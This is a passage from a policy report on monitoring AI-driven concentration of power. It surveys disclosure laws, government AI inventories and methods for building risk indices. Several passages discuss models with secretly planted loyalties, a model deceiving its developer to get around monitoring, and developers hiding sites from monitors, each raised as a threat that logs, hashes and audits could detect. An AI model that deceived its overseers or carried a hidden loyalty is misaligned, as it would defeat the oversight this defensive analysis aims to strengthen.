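Missing data are the most obvious problem. The Department of Housing and Urban Development withheld more than 100 documents about how DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, had used AI to pick housing rules and contracts to cancel. The Revolving Door Project notes that the department's reasons included "draft of AI prompt", which the group says is not a real legal privilege. Analysts can't treat an empty entry as evidence that nothing happened, but they can record the refusal, since a rise in refusals may be informative.

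Data can also arrive too late. On 9 September 2026, Epoch AI published its estimates of who was using computing power in December 2025. OpenAI's capacity had roughly quadrupled in each of the two preceding years, and at that rate it would have more than doubled again by the time the estimates came out. A monitor could extrapolate, but extrapolation would miss a sudden break from the trend.

Another defect is that the data often come from the actor being monitored. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its electrical capacity over time: about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. These are the clearest figures on any developer's growth. But a company that wanted to deceive a monitor could leave out a site. Because OpenAI rents from several cloud providers, the omission might be hard to spot in overhead images. Comparing its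 figures with the providers' records would be a better check.

Figures that look alike may not be comparable. The Transparency Index's average fell 17 points, from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this is a poor measure of how much more secretive the industry became. Wan and colleagues present the fall as a deterioration, yet only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the team deliberately made several of the others stricter. The set of companies also changed. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four newcomers scored 32, 26, 14 and 14, and without them the 2025 average is about 49. Participation fell too, with 30 per cent of the companies that the team contacted submitting reports, compared with 74 per cent a year earlier. Some of the decline is real, since AI21 Labs disclosed its training computing power in 2024 and then stopped.

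Comparing countries is also difficult. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some indicators may reflect American or Western assumptions, and that Chinese companies may coordinate with their government in ways the index doesn't capture. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers so far, and its companion dataset on chip ownership excludes smuggled chips from its estimates for China.

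### What disclosure laws could change

Laws could require companies to disclose much of the information they hold, such as the number of people with access to unreleased models, how they divide their computing power and the main terms of their government contracts. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China is using computing power without something like a "know your customer" scheme, which would make suppliers identify their customers.

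Governments could also create records that don't yet exist. Forethought proposes logs of government AI use that would count as federal records. Automation could help here, because AI systems can record their work automatically, unlike human officials. Forethought also proposes giving Congress's audit office more capacity to examine AI in national security and letting whistleblowers in that field talk to Congress. A legislature could also require agencies to report every change in the number of human approvals, which would cost little and fill one of the largest gaps.

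Even with full compliance, the public would not see classified use. Legislators and auditors with security clearances might see the records, but a public monitor might learn only that an inspection had happened. It would have to rely on the inspectors' judgment, and they might be reluctant to raise an alarm in a country where the ruling party controls the legislature.

Informal pressure, which Longview Philanthropy wants monitors to follow, leaves even less to disclose. Suppose an official hints to a chief executive that a merger will go more smoothly if the company drops a restriction on surveillance. The company drops it and publishes the new policy, as the law requires. The documents are all accurate, but they contain no record of the conversation. Unless someone discloses it, the monitor sees only a policy change that could have several innocent explanations.

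Even an honest company may not know that one of its models has a hidden loyalty. Longview Philanthropy suggests registering a hash of each model with an independent body. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file almost always changes the code. Inspectors could use it to check that an army was running the model they had tested. The hash would not help if an insider had planted the loyalty before the test, so inspectors would also need tamper-resistant logs of the training data and who had handled it. Longview Philanthropy warns that governments could misuse these mechanisms to control how companies train their models.

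## Laws that force disclosure about AI control and use

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to report specified facts to a regulator or the public. Several governments now impose these mandates on AI developers, and some require their own agencies to list the AI systems they use. Legislators wrote most of these rules to prevent accidents, weapons attacks and unfair treatment, so any information disclosed about who holds power is incidental. A monitor could still use that information, because companies would otherwise keep some of it private.

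Binding rules are rarer than legislative activity suggests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it identified were in binding law, and only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. The sample excludes the United States, where three states have passed laws that apply directly to the largest developers.

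### Which developers have to report

The EU and the American states both select developers by the computing power that went into training a model, measured in operations (single additions or multiplications). The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and the states' is 10^26, ten times higher. A common approximation for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model that uses a trillion parameters per token would cross the EU's threshold after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens and the states' threshold after about 17 trillion.

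The largest developers can now reach the threshold of 10^26 operations quickly. If one H100 chip sustains about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the 1.74 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI could reach it in about 40 hours. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide who must report, but as more models cross it, crossing it will be weaker evidence that a developer is ahead of its rivals. A separate federal executive order sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and lets an executive branch official, the director of the National Security Agency, choose the threshold that determines which models it covers.

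New York also applies a revenue test, so its heaviest duties fall only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. This spares small companies, but a developer with rich backers could train a very powerful model, sell nothing and keep the model for itself. With little revenue, it would avoid most of the reporting, even though exclusive access is one of the main routes to unchecked power.

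### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a developer to notify the European Commission once per model, within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has met or will meet the systemic-risk threshold. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite its size. The Commission must publish a list of the models that do pose such a risk, which a monitor could use to count how many independent companies can train the largest models. Developers also prepare technical documentation that covers training computing power, but they give it to regulators only on request and the public doesn't see it. Notifications may arrive before training ends, which would make them a leading indicator for the Commission but not for outsiders.

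The Act also creates a database of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many uses in policing, migration, welfare and employment. Suppliers must register these systems before putting them on the market, and public authorities must register that they use them. Most of the database will be public, but entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control contain less information and go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even when a private contractor runs them.

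These exemptions hide much of the information a monitor most needs. If the imaginary agency that replaced a justice ministry lawyer with software were a police force, its surveillance system might appear in the closed section. If it were an intelligence service, the system would probably not appear at all. The Commission could recover some of this information without exposing any investigation by publishing the number of closed-section entries for each country and each type of use. Outsiders who saw a sudden jump in one country would at least know where to direct questions.

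The database won't be much help in the near term. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties on high-risk systems. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Schwab and colleagues also cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that repeated delays have weakened the Act and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile.

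### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers must also send that office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

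The internal-use summaries are the most promising part for a monitor, because they concern models that outsiders may not know exist. But legislators made the summaries confidential and took these assessments out of the public disclosure requirements, according to another California Legislature analysis. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The remaining protections cover employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who discovered that a model secretly favoured the chief executive might not qualify.

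New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it adopts some of California's key definitions, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries are similar to California's, but developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes that the public can also report suspected incidents. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. Its current guidance gives developers 30 days after each quarter to file their internal-use summaries, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

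New York also requires developers to disclose who owns them. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out the relevant section of the act, which requires a privately held developer to name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or has done so in the past five years. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, so an investor with 49 per cent would not appear. A developer that lists its shares could therefore disclose less to DIGIT than before, although securities law would require other disclosures.

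Ownership is also a poor measure of control. A founder with 4 per cent of the shares may hold most of the votes, and an investor with 20 per cent may have no say in how the company uses its models. A better form would require developers to state who can appoint or remove the chief executive, and who can overrule a decision about a model. DIGIT must publish a list of registered developers, but the act doesn't clearly require it to publish their owners. The act's exemptions from public-records law mention incident reports and internal-use assessments, not ownership statements, so a journalist might be able to obtain the statements by request.

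The penalties are small for companies of this size. The fine for failing to register is up to $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue at which the duty begins. The fine for violating the main reporting duties is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company hiding an attempt to gain unchecked power would treat these fines as a minor expense, though a company that merely disliked paperwork would probably comply to protect its reputation.

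Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond California and New York. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on the auditor's access and on publishing results. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the whistleblower and state disclosure duties start on 1 January 2027, but the frameworks and audits start only on 1 January 2028. An audit could establish whether a company follows its own rules about who may change a model, if it has written any.

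### Why an obedient system can escape these laws

All of these state laws depend on a definition of catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines it as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

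A coup carried out with obedient AI might do none of these. If a general ordered drones to surround parliament, the drones would be under human control and might not hurt anyone. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and officials concentrating power would usually claim that their orders were lawful. A developer could conscientiously assess its internal use every quarter and never consider whether a few executives were gaining power over everyone else.

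The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. Unauthorised modification of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an employee planted a secret loyalty in a model and the company found it before it caused such harm, the company would not have to report it under that heading. The company might have to report a model that deceived it to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The framework rules are more useful, because they require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from unauthorised changes by insiders as well as outsiders. Those descriptions could be used as an indicator of how many people would have to cooperate to plant a secret loyalty.

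Another gap is that a developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use, however capable the model is. The report is required only when the developer deploys the model, which the RAISE Act defines as making it available to a third party for purposes other than development or evaluation.

The laws also handle slow change poorly. Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 and the EU AI Act and found no duty to report near misses, no mechanism for combining related incidents that are too small to report individually, and no way to escalate a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible. Gradual concentration of power may consist entirely of small events that are hard to reverse, so a monitor would have to combine them itself, using whatever information is public.

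### What governments report about themselves

US federal agencies publish annual inventories of their AI use cases and send them to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises agencies. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to list individual uses, and other agencies can withhold entries that the law prevents them from sharing. The Revolving Door Project cites Brookings' count of more than 3,600 uses in 2025, up 69 per cent from 2024 and five times the 2023 total. A few large agencies, including the Justice Department, accounted for much of this. Some of the growth may reflect better reporting, so a monitor should follow particular uses, such as software that recommends arrests, more closely than the total.

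The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 15 of the 20 agencies with AI inventories had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data. More recent cases suggest that the inventories still omit important uses. According to a *Lawfare* analysis that the Revolving Door Project cites, the two main immigration enforcement agencies each use dozens of AI tools and have not publicly disclosed all of them.

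Even an honest inventory can miss some uses of AI. The Revolving Door Project describes reporting by 404 Media that local and state police ran more than 4,000 immigration-related searches of a licence-plate camera network for federal authorities. The federal agency had no contract for the network, so it could have left the tool off its inventory. The group also cites a report that DOGE staff used Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to analyse data at the Department of Homeland Security without the department's approval. Officials who use AI without permission are unlikely to register it, although this is the kind of use a monitor would most want to find.

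Government policy, rather than statute, requires British departments to publish records describing their algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact directly with people, and it allows exemptions on grounds such as national security. Compliance was slow at first. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025.

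The Netherlands opened a public Algorithm Register in December 2022, but there was no general legal duty to use it. The Netherlands Court of Audit later asked government organisations directly which AI systems they were using or testing. *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024) reported that only about 5 per cent of these systems were in the register, so a monitor that relied on the register alone would have missed most of them. This is the best evidence on completeness because the auditors could compare the register with an independent list.

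One advantage of the British and Dutch formats is that they include a field where officials describe human involvement in the decision, which is close to the missing count of human approvals. For example, a department might write that a caseworker reviews every recommendation. If a later version dropped that sentence, the change would be a specific warning that is easy to detect, so a monitor should save old versions.

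The table matches each law or register to the indicator that it could best supply.

| Law or register | Who reports, and when | What the public sees | Indicator it could feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Developers, for each model above 10^25 operations | List of models with systemic risk | Number of independent companies at the frontier |
| EU high-risk database | Suppliers and public authorities, before sale or use | Everything outside the closed section | Spread of AI into decisions about citizens |
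| California's SB 53 | Developers, at each release; quarterly on internal use | Frameworks and release reports | Use of unreleased models, for regulators only |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California; ownership every two years or on change | Frameworks, release reports, registered developers | Changes in who owns a developer |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Large developers, through annual audits from 2028 | Audit results, under publication rules | Whether developers obey their own controls |
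| US federal inventories | Civilian agencies, annually | Entries that agencies can lawfully share | Growth of AI in law enforcement |
| UK and Dutch records | Public bodies, for tools within scope | Descriptions of each tool | Loss of human review |

### A voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

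The accord has some advantages over the state laws: it includes Nvidia, which matters mainly as a chipmaker, and companies could appoint auditors before the Illinois duty begins in 2028. But a signatory can dismiss an auditor who asks awkward questions, whereas the Illinois attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaks SB 315. Trump also said that he would name the person who oversees the accord, and someone chosen by the president would be poorly placed to warn about White House pressure on the companies. The accord could supply useful audit findings if companies published them, but a monitor shouldn't assume that a company is being properly checked because it has an auditor.

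### Objections to disclosure

Companies worry that disclosure will reveal trade secrets or help attackers. The RAISE Act lets them redact published documents for these reasons, or to protect public safety and national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years. This compromise is sensible, but it works only if somebody later reads the originals.

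Much of the information a monitor needs is not very sensitive. For example, the number of people who must approve a change to a model doesn't reveal how the model works. Their names are more sensitive, because a foreign intelligence service could use them as a list of targets. A company could give the names to an auditor and publish only the totals. If even a total were sensitive, the auditor could answer a fixed yes-or-no question each quarter, such as whether the number of outside institutions with access had fallen. That answer would still be enough to compare with a threshold.

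Cost is a weaker objection for the developers that these laws cover. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford five staff and an outside auditor, and New York charges the large developers for the cost of running its office. Duties on government are harder to assess. Forethought concedes that some rules could slow AI adoption, which would be dangerous if rival countries moved faster, and prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly. Automatic logging should reduce it less than a new committee for every decision would.

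Some opponents object to having different rules in every state. The Revolving Door Project describes a March 2026 White House legislative framework intended to block state AI laws on the ground that a patchwork would undermine innovation. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers consider the three frontier laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, which weakens this argument. But if Congress overrode the state laws without creating an equivalent, a monitor that depended on state filings would lose them, so it should keep its own copies and look for other sources.

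The most serious objection is that the state could learn much more about companies through these laws than citizens learn about the state. New York's office can pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies at its discretion, and those reports remain exempt from public-records law. Officials could learn which company had the strongest unreleased model and press that company for access without citizens knowing that the model existed or that officials had asked for it.

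Confidential reporting to an auditor can reduce this danger, but how well it works depends on who appoints the auditor and who reads the findings. An auditor paid by the company may be too lenient, and one who answers to the president could end up gathering intelligence for him or her. New York partly addresses this by requiring DIGIT, from 2028, to send an annual report with anonymised information about incidents to the minority leaders of both legislative chambers as well as to the governor. A stronger version would also give opposition legislators the quarterly summaries and require the office to log every official who received them, so that the state would have to disclose its own use of the information it collected.

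### New duties that would fill the largest gaps

Keeping logs of government AI use would address the biggest imbalance. Forethought proposes making these logs federal records but doesn't specify what they should contain. To be useful to a monitor, each entry should identify the system and its version, the official who gave the instruction, the legal authority for it, what the system did and which humans approved it. An auditor could then work out how many approvals an order received and how long each person spent on it.

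The logs should also record refusals. Forethought points out that several South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse. If an AI system that had replaced such an officer refused an order, and a technician then altered the system to make it comply, the log would contain evidence that the check the officer used to provide was gone. Few other sources would reveal this.

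Even if a contract forbids the supplier to retain data, a statute could make the agency keep the log. The statute should state explicitly that prompts and outputs are records, which would make refusals like the housing department's harder to justify. The agency shouldn't hold the only copy. If it sent a hash of each day's log to an auditor who answered to the legislature, later deletions would be detectable even though the auditor had not seen any classified text. The public could receive monthly totals. Forethought thinks Congress is more likely to adopt rules like these through the annual defence and intelligence bills, which it has to pass, than through a separate law.

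A second mandate would make developers disclose who has access to unreleased models. The quarterly summaries in California and New York provide a ready-made channel, but the duty would have to begin when a model entered substantial internal use, and it would have to cover developers with little revenue. For each model, the developer would report:

- how many people can use it, grouped by the institution they answer to;
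- how many can use a version without the normal safeguards;
- what they use it for, in broad categories;
- who can grant or withdraw access.

Quarterly filing would be too slow for a sudden change, so the developer should report within a few days if an outside institution loses access or a government body gains it. The public could see the totals, and an auditor could check them against the developer's login records.

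State legislatures could impose most of this on companies, but they would have trouble reaching the federal government. The RAISE Act covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations, so it appears not to cover a frontier model that the government trained itself. If the federal government merged the leading developers into a national project, those companies might stop filing. Only Congress could require such a project to report who had access, and it would be much easier to enact that requirement before the project existed than to impose it on the people already running it.

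## Combining indicators: a single index or a dashboard

Even if disclosure laws supplied all the missing figures, analysts would still have to decide how to interpret them together. The number of outside approvers, a developer's ownership and a list of people with access to an unreleased model have no common unit. Analysts can merge them into a composite index or show them separately in a dashboard. An index is easier to follow, but two countries with very different problems can get the same score.

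The standard guide to building an index is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). The European Commission's Joint Research Centre co-wrote it and later built the COIN Tool, which applies many of its recommendations to scoreboards as well as composite indices. The handbook sets out ten steps:

1. Define the concept and its parts.
2. Choose relevant, sound and measurable indicators.
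3. Estimate missing values.
4. Examine how the indicators vary together.
5. Normalise the indicators, which means putting them on a common scale.
6. Weight the indicators and aggregate them into one number.
7. Test how much the result depends on the choices made so far.
8. Go back to the data to see what drives each score.
9. Compare the index with other measures.
10. Present the results clearly.

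### Before the arithmetic

The OECD criticises indices that mix inputs with outputs, such as an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products. An index of AI power concentration would have the same flaw if it added an input, such as a developer's computing power, to an output, such as the number of court orders a government has ignored. Computing power might rise years before any government ignored a court order, so the sum would be a poor measure of either.

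Missing values are a bigger problem here than in most fields. Most methods for estimating them assume that a value's chance of being missing doesn't depend on the value itself. This assumption fails when people with high incomes are less likely to report what they earn, or when agencies withhold records because the contents are embarrassing. If analysts filled the gap with the average for other agencies, the most secretive agency would look ordinary. No statistical test can show that a value is missing for this kind of reason, so it is safer to mark it as unknown.

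Examining how indicators vary together helps analysts find those that measure the same thing. But the OECD advises against this analysis when there are few cases and many indicators. A monitor of frontier developers might have twenty indicators and five companies, so its designers would have to use argument instead to decide which indicators overlap.

### Putting indicators on one scale

The handbook describes nine ways to normalise an indicator, and they can give very different impressions of the same fact. Suppose five countries have automated 2, 4, 5, 8 and 41 per cent of the posts in their security forces. By rank, the country at 8 per cent is the second most automated. The min-max method instead gives each country a score between 0 and 1:

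score = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The country at 8 per cent scores 0.15, because the country at 41 per cent sets the top of the scale. Standardisation, which measures distance from the average in standard deviations, puts the 8 per cent country slightly below average. Analysts could also divide by a fixed reference point, such as 10 per cent, Davidson's rough figure for a coup, which would give a score of 0.8.

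If the most automated country cut its share from 41 to 10 per cent, the min-max score of the country at 8 per cent would jump from 0.15 to 0.75, even though nothing had changed in that country. This makes min-max scores a poor basis for an alarm, though they may be acceptable in a league table. Percentile bands have a similar defect, because some country is always in the top 5 per cent, even when every country is safe. A fixed reference point of 10 per cent avoids both problems, but someone has to justify that choice.

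Another method uses the percentage change since the previous year. It would flag a country that went from 2 to 4 per cent but make a rise from 41 to 45 per cent look minor, so a monitor needs both the level and the rate of change.

### Choosing the weights

Now suppose that analysts score two countries on four risks, from 0 (no concern) to 1 (greatest concern).

| Risk | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
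| Automation of the security forces | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ministries' dependence on one AI supplier | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Exclusive access to the strongest models | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Loss of legislative oversight | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Country B's soldiers are human, and its ministries can easily change AI suppliers. But only a few officials have access to the best models, and parliament can't see how they use them.

With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is 0.5 for both countries. If the designers put 30 per cent of the weight on each of exclusive access and loss of oversight, and 20 per cent on each of the other risks, B's score rises to 0.58 and A's stays at 0.5. If they swap the weights, B's score falls to 0.42 and A looks more dangerous. The ranking depends only on whether exclusive access and loss of oversight together carry more than half the weight.

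Most composite indices weight their indicators equally, but equal weighting isn't neutral. An index with six indicators of computing power and two of judicial independence would give computing power three-quarters of the total weight. GDP avoids this problem because market prices provide weights for adding unlike goods, but there are no such prices for working out how many published contracts would make up for the loss of a judge.

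The OECD reviews several ways to choose weights and concludes that they are value judgements whichever method the designers use. Statistical methods can group indicators that move together, but correlation doesn't show which of them matters most. The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each country the weights that produce its best score, so no government can complain of unfair treatment. It would be a very bad choice here because, without limits on the weights, country B could put all the weight on its first two risks, ignore the rest and score 0.1.

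Experts can also set the weights. In a budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the indicators. This works for up to about a dozen indicators. In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare indicators two at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. Eight indicators need 28 comparisons, while the 72 entries in the simplest version of the AI Power Disparity Index would need 2,556.

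The handbook applies several of these methods to the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations measure that combines eight indicators, such as patents and years of schooling. South Korea ranks fifth of 23 countries with equal weights and second under the analytic hierarchy process, which gives more weight to technology exports and university enrolment. The Netherlands drops from sixth to eleventh. Finland comes first under every method, but a monitor can't assume that the country it is worried about will have such a stable rank.

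The OECD suggests that ordinary voters are the right "experts" for the broadest choices, such as how to weigh the economy against the environment. The same argument applies to weighing a court against a legislature, though voters would struggle with technical indicators.

### Whether one safeguard can replace another

Besides setting weights, the designers have to choose a rule for combining the four scores. They could use the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root. They could apply the geometric mean to the risks or to the safeguards, where each safeguard is one minus the corresponding risk. They could also report only the highest risk.

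| Rule, with equal weights | A's risk | B's risk | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of risks | 0.5 | 0.5 | Any safeguard can replace any other at a fixed rate |
| Geometric mean of risks | 0.5 | 0.3 | One strong safeguard greatly reduces the danger |
| One minus geometric mean of safeguards | 0.5 | 0.7 | A strong safeguard can only partly make up for a weak one |
| Highest risk | 0.5 | 0.9 | No safeguard can replace another |

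B's risks have a geometric mean of 0.3 because the two low scores reduce the product. A low figure would make sense if each safeguard could stop a takeover alone, as when a judge and a ministry lawyer can each veto a surveillance order. But human soldiers don't stop officials from using exclusive models to plan a campaign against their opponents, so the figure understates the danger.

B's safeguards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and their geometric mean is also 0.3, which implies a risk of 0.7. Under this rule, strong safeguards cannot easily offset a further decline in a weak one. If legislative oversight fell from 0.1 to 0.05, another safeguard would have to double to compensate, and the two at 0.9 cannot double because the maximum is 1. Strengthening a weak safeguard also lowers the risk score more than strengthening a strong one by the same amount. Raising oversight from 0.1 to 0.2 would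 cut the score by about 0.06, while raising a safeguard from 0.9 to 1 would cut it by less than 0.01. Under the arithmetic mean, both changes would cut it by 0.025, so a government could get the same reduction from whichever change was easier.

If an index reports only the highest risk score among its indicators, low scores elsewhere cannot offset a failure, but one bad measurement can determine the overall score. If each of twenty indicators had an independent 5 per cent chance of reading falsely high, at least one would do so 64 per cent of the time.

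The OECD also describes a method that compares countries in pairs, adds up the weights of the indicators on which each does worse, and finds the ranking that best fits these comparisons. This method prevents compensation but ignores how much worse a country does. Countries A and B would tie because each does worse on two risks, and they would still tie if B's two bad scores were 0.51.

None of these rules suits every pair of safeguards. Two independent vetoes can partly replace each other, but neither is much use if nobody keeps records of the orders. Designers would have to decide which safeguards can replace each other before choosing a formula.

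### V-Dem's compromise

Political scientists faced a similar choice when they set out to measure democracy. Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, is a project at the University of Gothenburg that covers 182 countries. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, explain how its electoral democracy index combines five components, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials (O), suffrage (S), clean elections (E), freedom of association (G), and freedom of expression and alternative sources of information (M). The formula is

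index = ½ × (O × S × E × G × M) + ½ × (O/8 + S/8 + E/4 + G/4 + M/4)

The multiplication treats every component as necessary, because the right to vote means little if the opposition can't stand or officials invent the results. The weighted average lets components partly replace each other. Coppedge and colleagues argue that a country with restricted voting is less undemocratic if the excluded people can still organise, strike and read independent newspapers, as in Switzerland before 1971, than if they can't, as in Mussolini's Italy. They see merit in both arguments and no strong reason to prefer either, so they give the multiplication and the weighted average equal weight.

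Suppose a country scores 1 on everything except clean elections, where it scores 0.2. Its weighted average is 0.8 and its product is 0.2, so its index, the average of the two, is 0.5. A country that scored 0.8 on all five components would have the same weighted average but a product of 0.33, giving it an index of 0.56. If the same method combined the four safeguards in the earlier example, with equal weights, the implied risk would be slightly higher for country B (0.75) than for country A (0.72).

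Coppedge and colleagues report that the official formula correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with several alternatives, including pure multiplication and pure addition. Researchers comparing countries can therefore expect similar results from these formulas. The choice matters more for an alarm, because the more multiplicative formulas give lower scores on average, and a fixed threshold of 0.5 would catch different countries under each formula. The formulas also agree partly because most of the underlying variables are strongly correlated, which may not be true of the early signs of AI power concentration. For example, a government could restrict access to models long before it interfered with the courts.

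### How disagreement becomes an interval

Many of V-Dem's indicators are based on ratings by experts, usually at least five per question. Suppose a monitor similarly asked five experts to rate a legislature's oversight of AI from 0 (none) to 4 (full), and they answered 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1. The simple average is 2.4, but the expert who answered 1 may see the same facts as the others and apply stricter standards.

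V-Dem uses a statistical model to separate the two. Experts also rate short descriptions of invented countries, and some rate more than one real country. If the expert who answered 1 also marked the invented countries a step lower than everyone else, the model would treat that 1 as closer to a 2. It also gives less weight to experts whose answers fit poorly with the others'. The model produces a range of plausible values with a probability for each. V-Dem publishes the middle value and an interval that contains 68 per cent of the probability. The interval widens when experts disagree or few of them answer.

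An interval can stop readers from treating a small difference as a fact. If a country's estimated risk is 0.58, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.64, and the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 37 per cent chance that the true value is above 0.6. But the interval reflects only what the experts know. If a general had secretly gained the loyalty of a drone fleet, all five experts might still rate civilian control of the army highly, which would produce a narrow interval that is wrong.

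Ratings also depend on who the experts are. Coppedge and colleagues found that experts consistently rated their own country more harshly than foreign experts did. No other personal characteristic they tested consistently predicted ratings. V-Dem's model allows for differences in standards between countries' experts, but a small monitor that relied on exiles for one country and foreign academics for another might have too few ratings to do so.

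### Testing the choices

An expert interval doesn't include uncertainty about the formula itself. The OECD recommends two further tests. Uncertainty analysis varies the designers' choices, such as the indicators, weights and aggregation rule, to see how much the scores change. Sensitivity analysis identifies which of those choices changes the scores most.

One simulation in the handbook draws each weight at random between 0 and 1, divides the weights by their total, and repeats this 10,000 times. In the example, country B would come out riskier than country A in about half of the draws under the arithmetic mean, and in about 92 per cent under the geometric mean of safeguards. Under the geometric mean, B scores as riskier whenever exclusive access and loss of oversight together carry more than about 27 per cent of the weight. The dispute over weights therefore matters much less once the designers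 agree that a strong safeguard can't fully make up for a weak one.

Looking at the underlying indicators is a simpler check. Finland and Japan score 74 and 70 on the handbook's version of the Technology Achievement Index, but Finland scores 19 for patents and 86 for internet use, while Japan scores 100 and 21, so advice that suited one would not help the other. Presentation can also mislead. In the handbook's colour chart, Finland's 19 for patents is labelled "well below average" and Japan's 21 for internet use only "below average", because the boundary is at 20.

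An index of AI power concentration is harder to validate by comparison with other measures. V-Dem's electoral index correlates at 0.85 and 0.90 with two older democracy ratings, which is some evidence that it measures what it is meant to. There is no established measure of AI power to compare a new index with, and there has been no AI-enabled coup to test it against.

### One number or several

The best argument for an index is that people will notice it. The OECD says that a single figure is often easier for the public to interpret than many separate indicators, attracts media interest and helps hold governments to account. A newspaper is more likely to report that a country's risk has risen from 0.4 to 0.6 than to print twenty charts. A single number also makes it easier to compare countries and years. It provides a clear threshold too, so officials who would prefer not to act can't point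 to the one indicator that improved.

A single index score such as 0.58 looks far more precise than the judgments behind it. A government that disliked its score could dispute the weights instead of discussing the facts, and since no weights are objectively correct, the argument might never end. The government could also raise its score easily, because under an arithmetic mean, publishing more contracts could offset the loss of a judge's veto.

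A single index also treats power as a quantity that can be added up, whereas the AI Power Disparity Index treats it as a relation between two actors. If a president gained power over the courts while developers lost power over universities, the national total might not change, but citizens would be in much greater danger.

V-Dem (2026) avoids some of these problems by listing the additive part, the multiplicative part and the components as separate indices beneath the headline figure, so a critic who rejects the formula can still use the data.

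### A dashboard with rules for combinations

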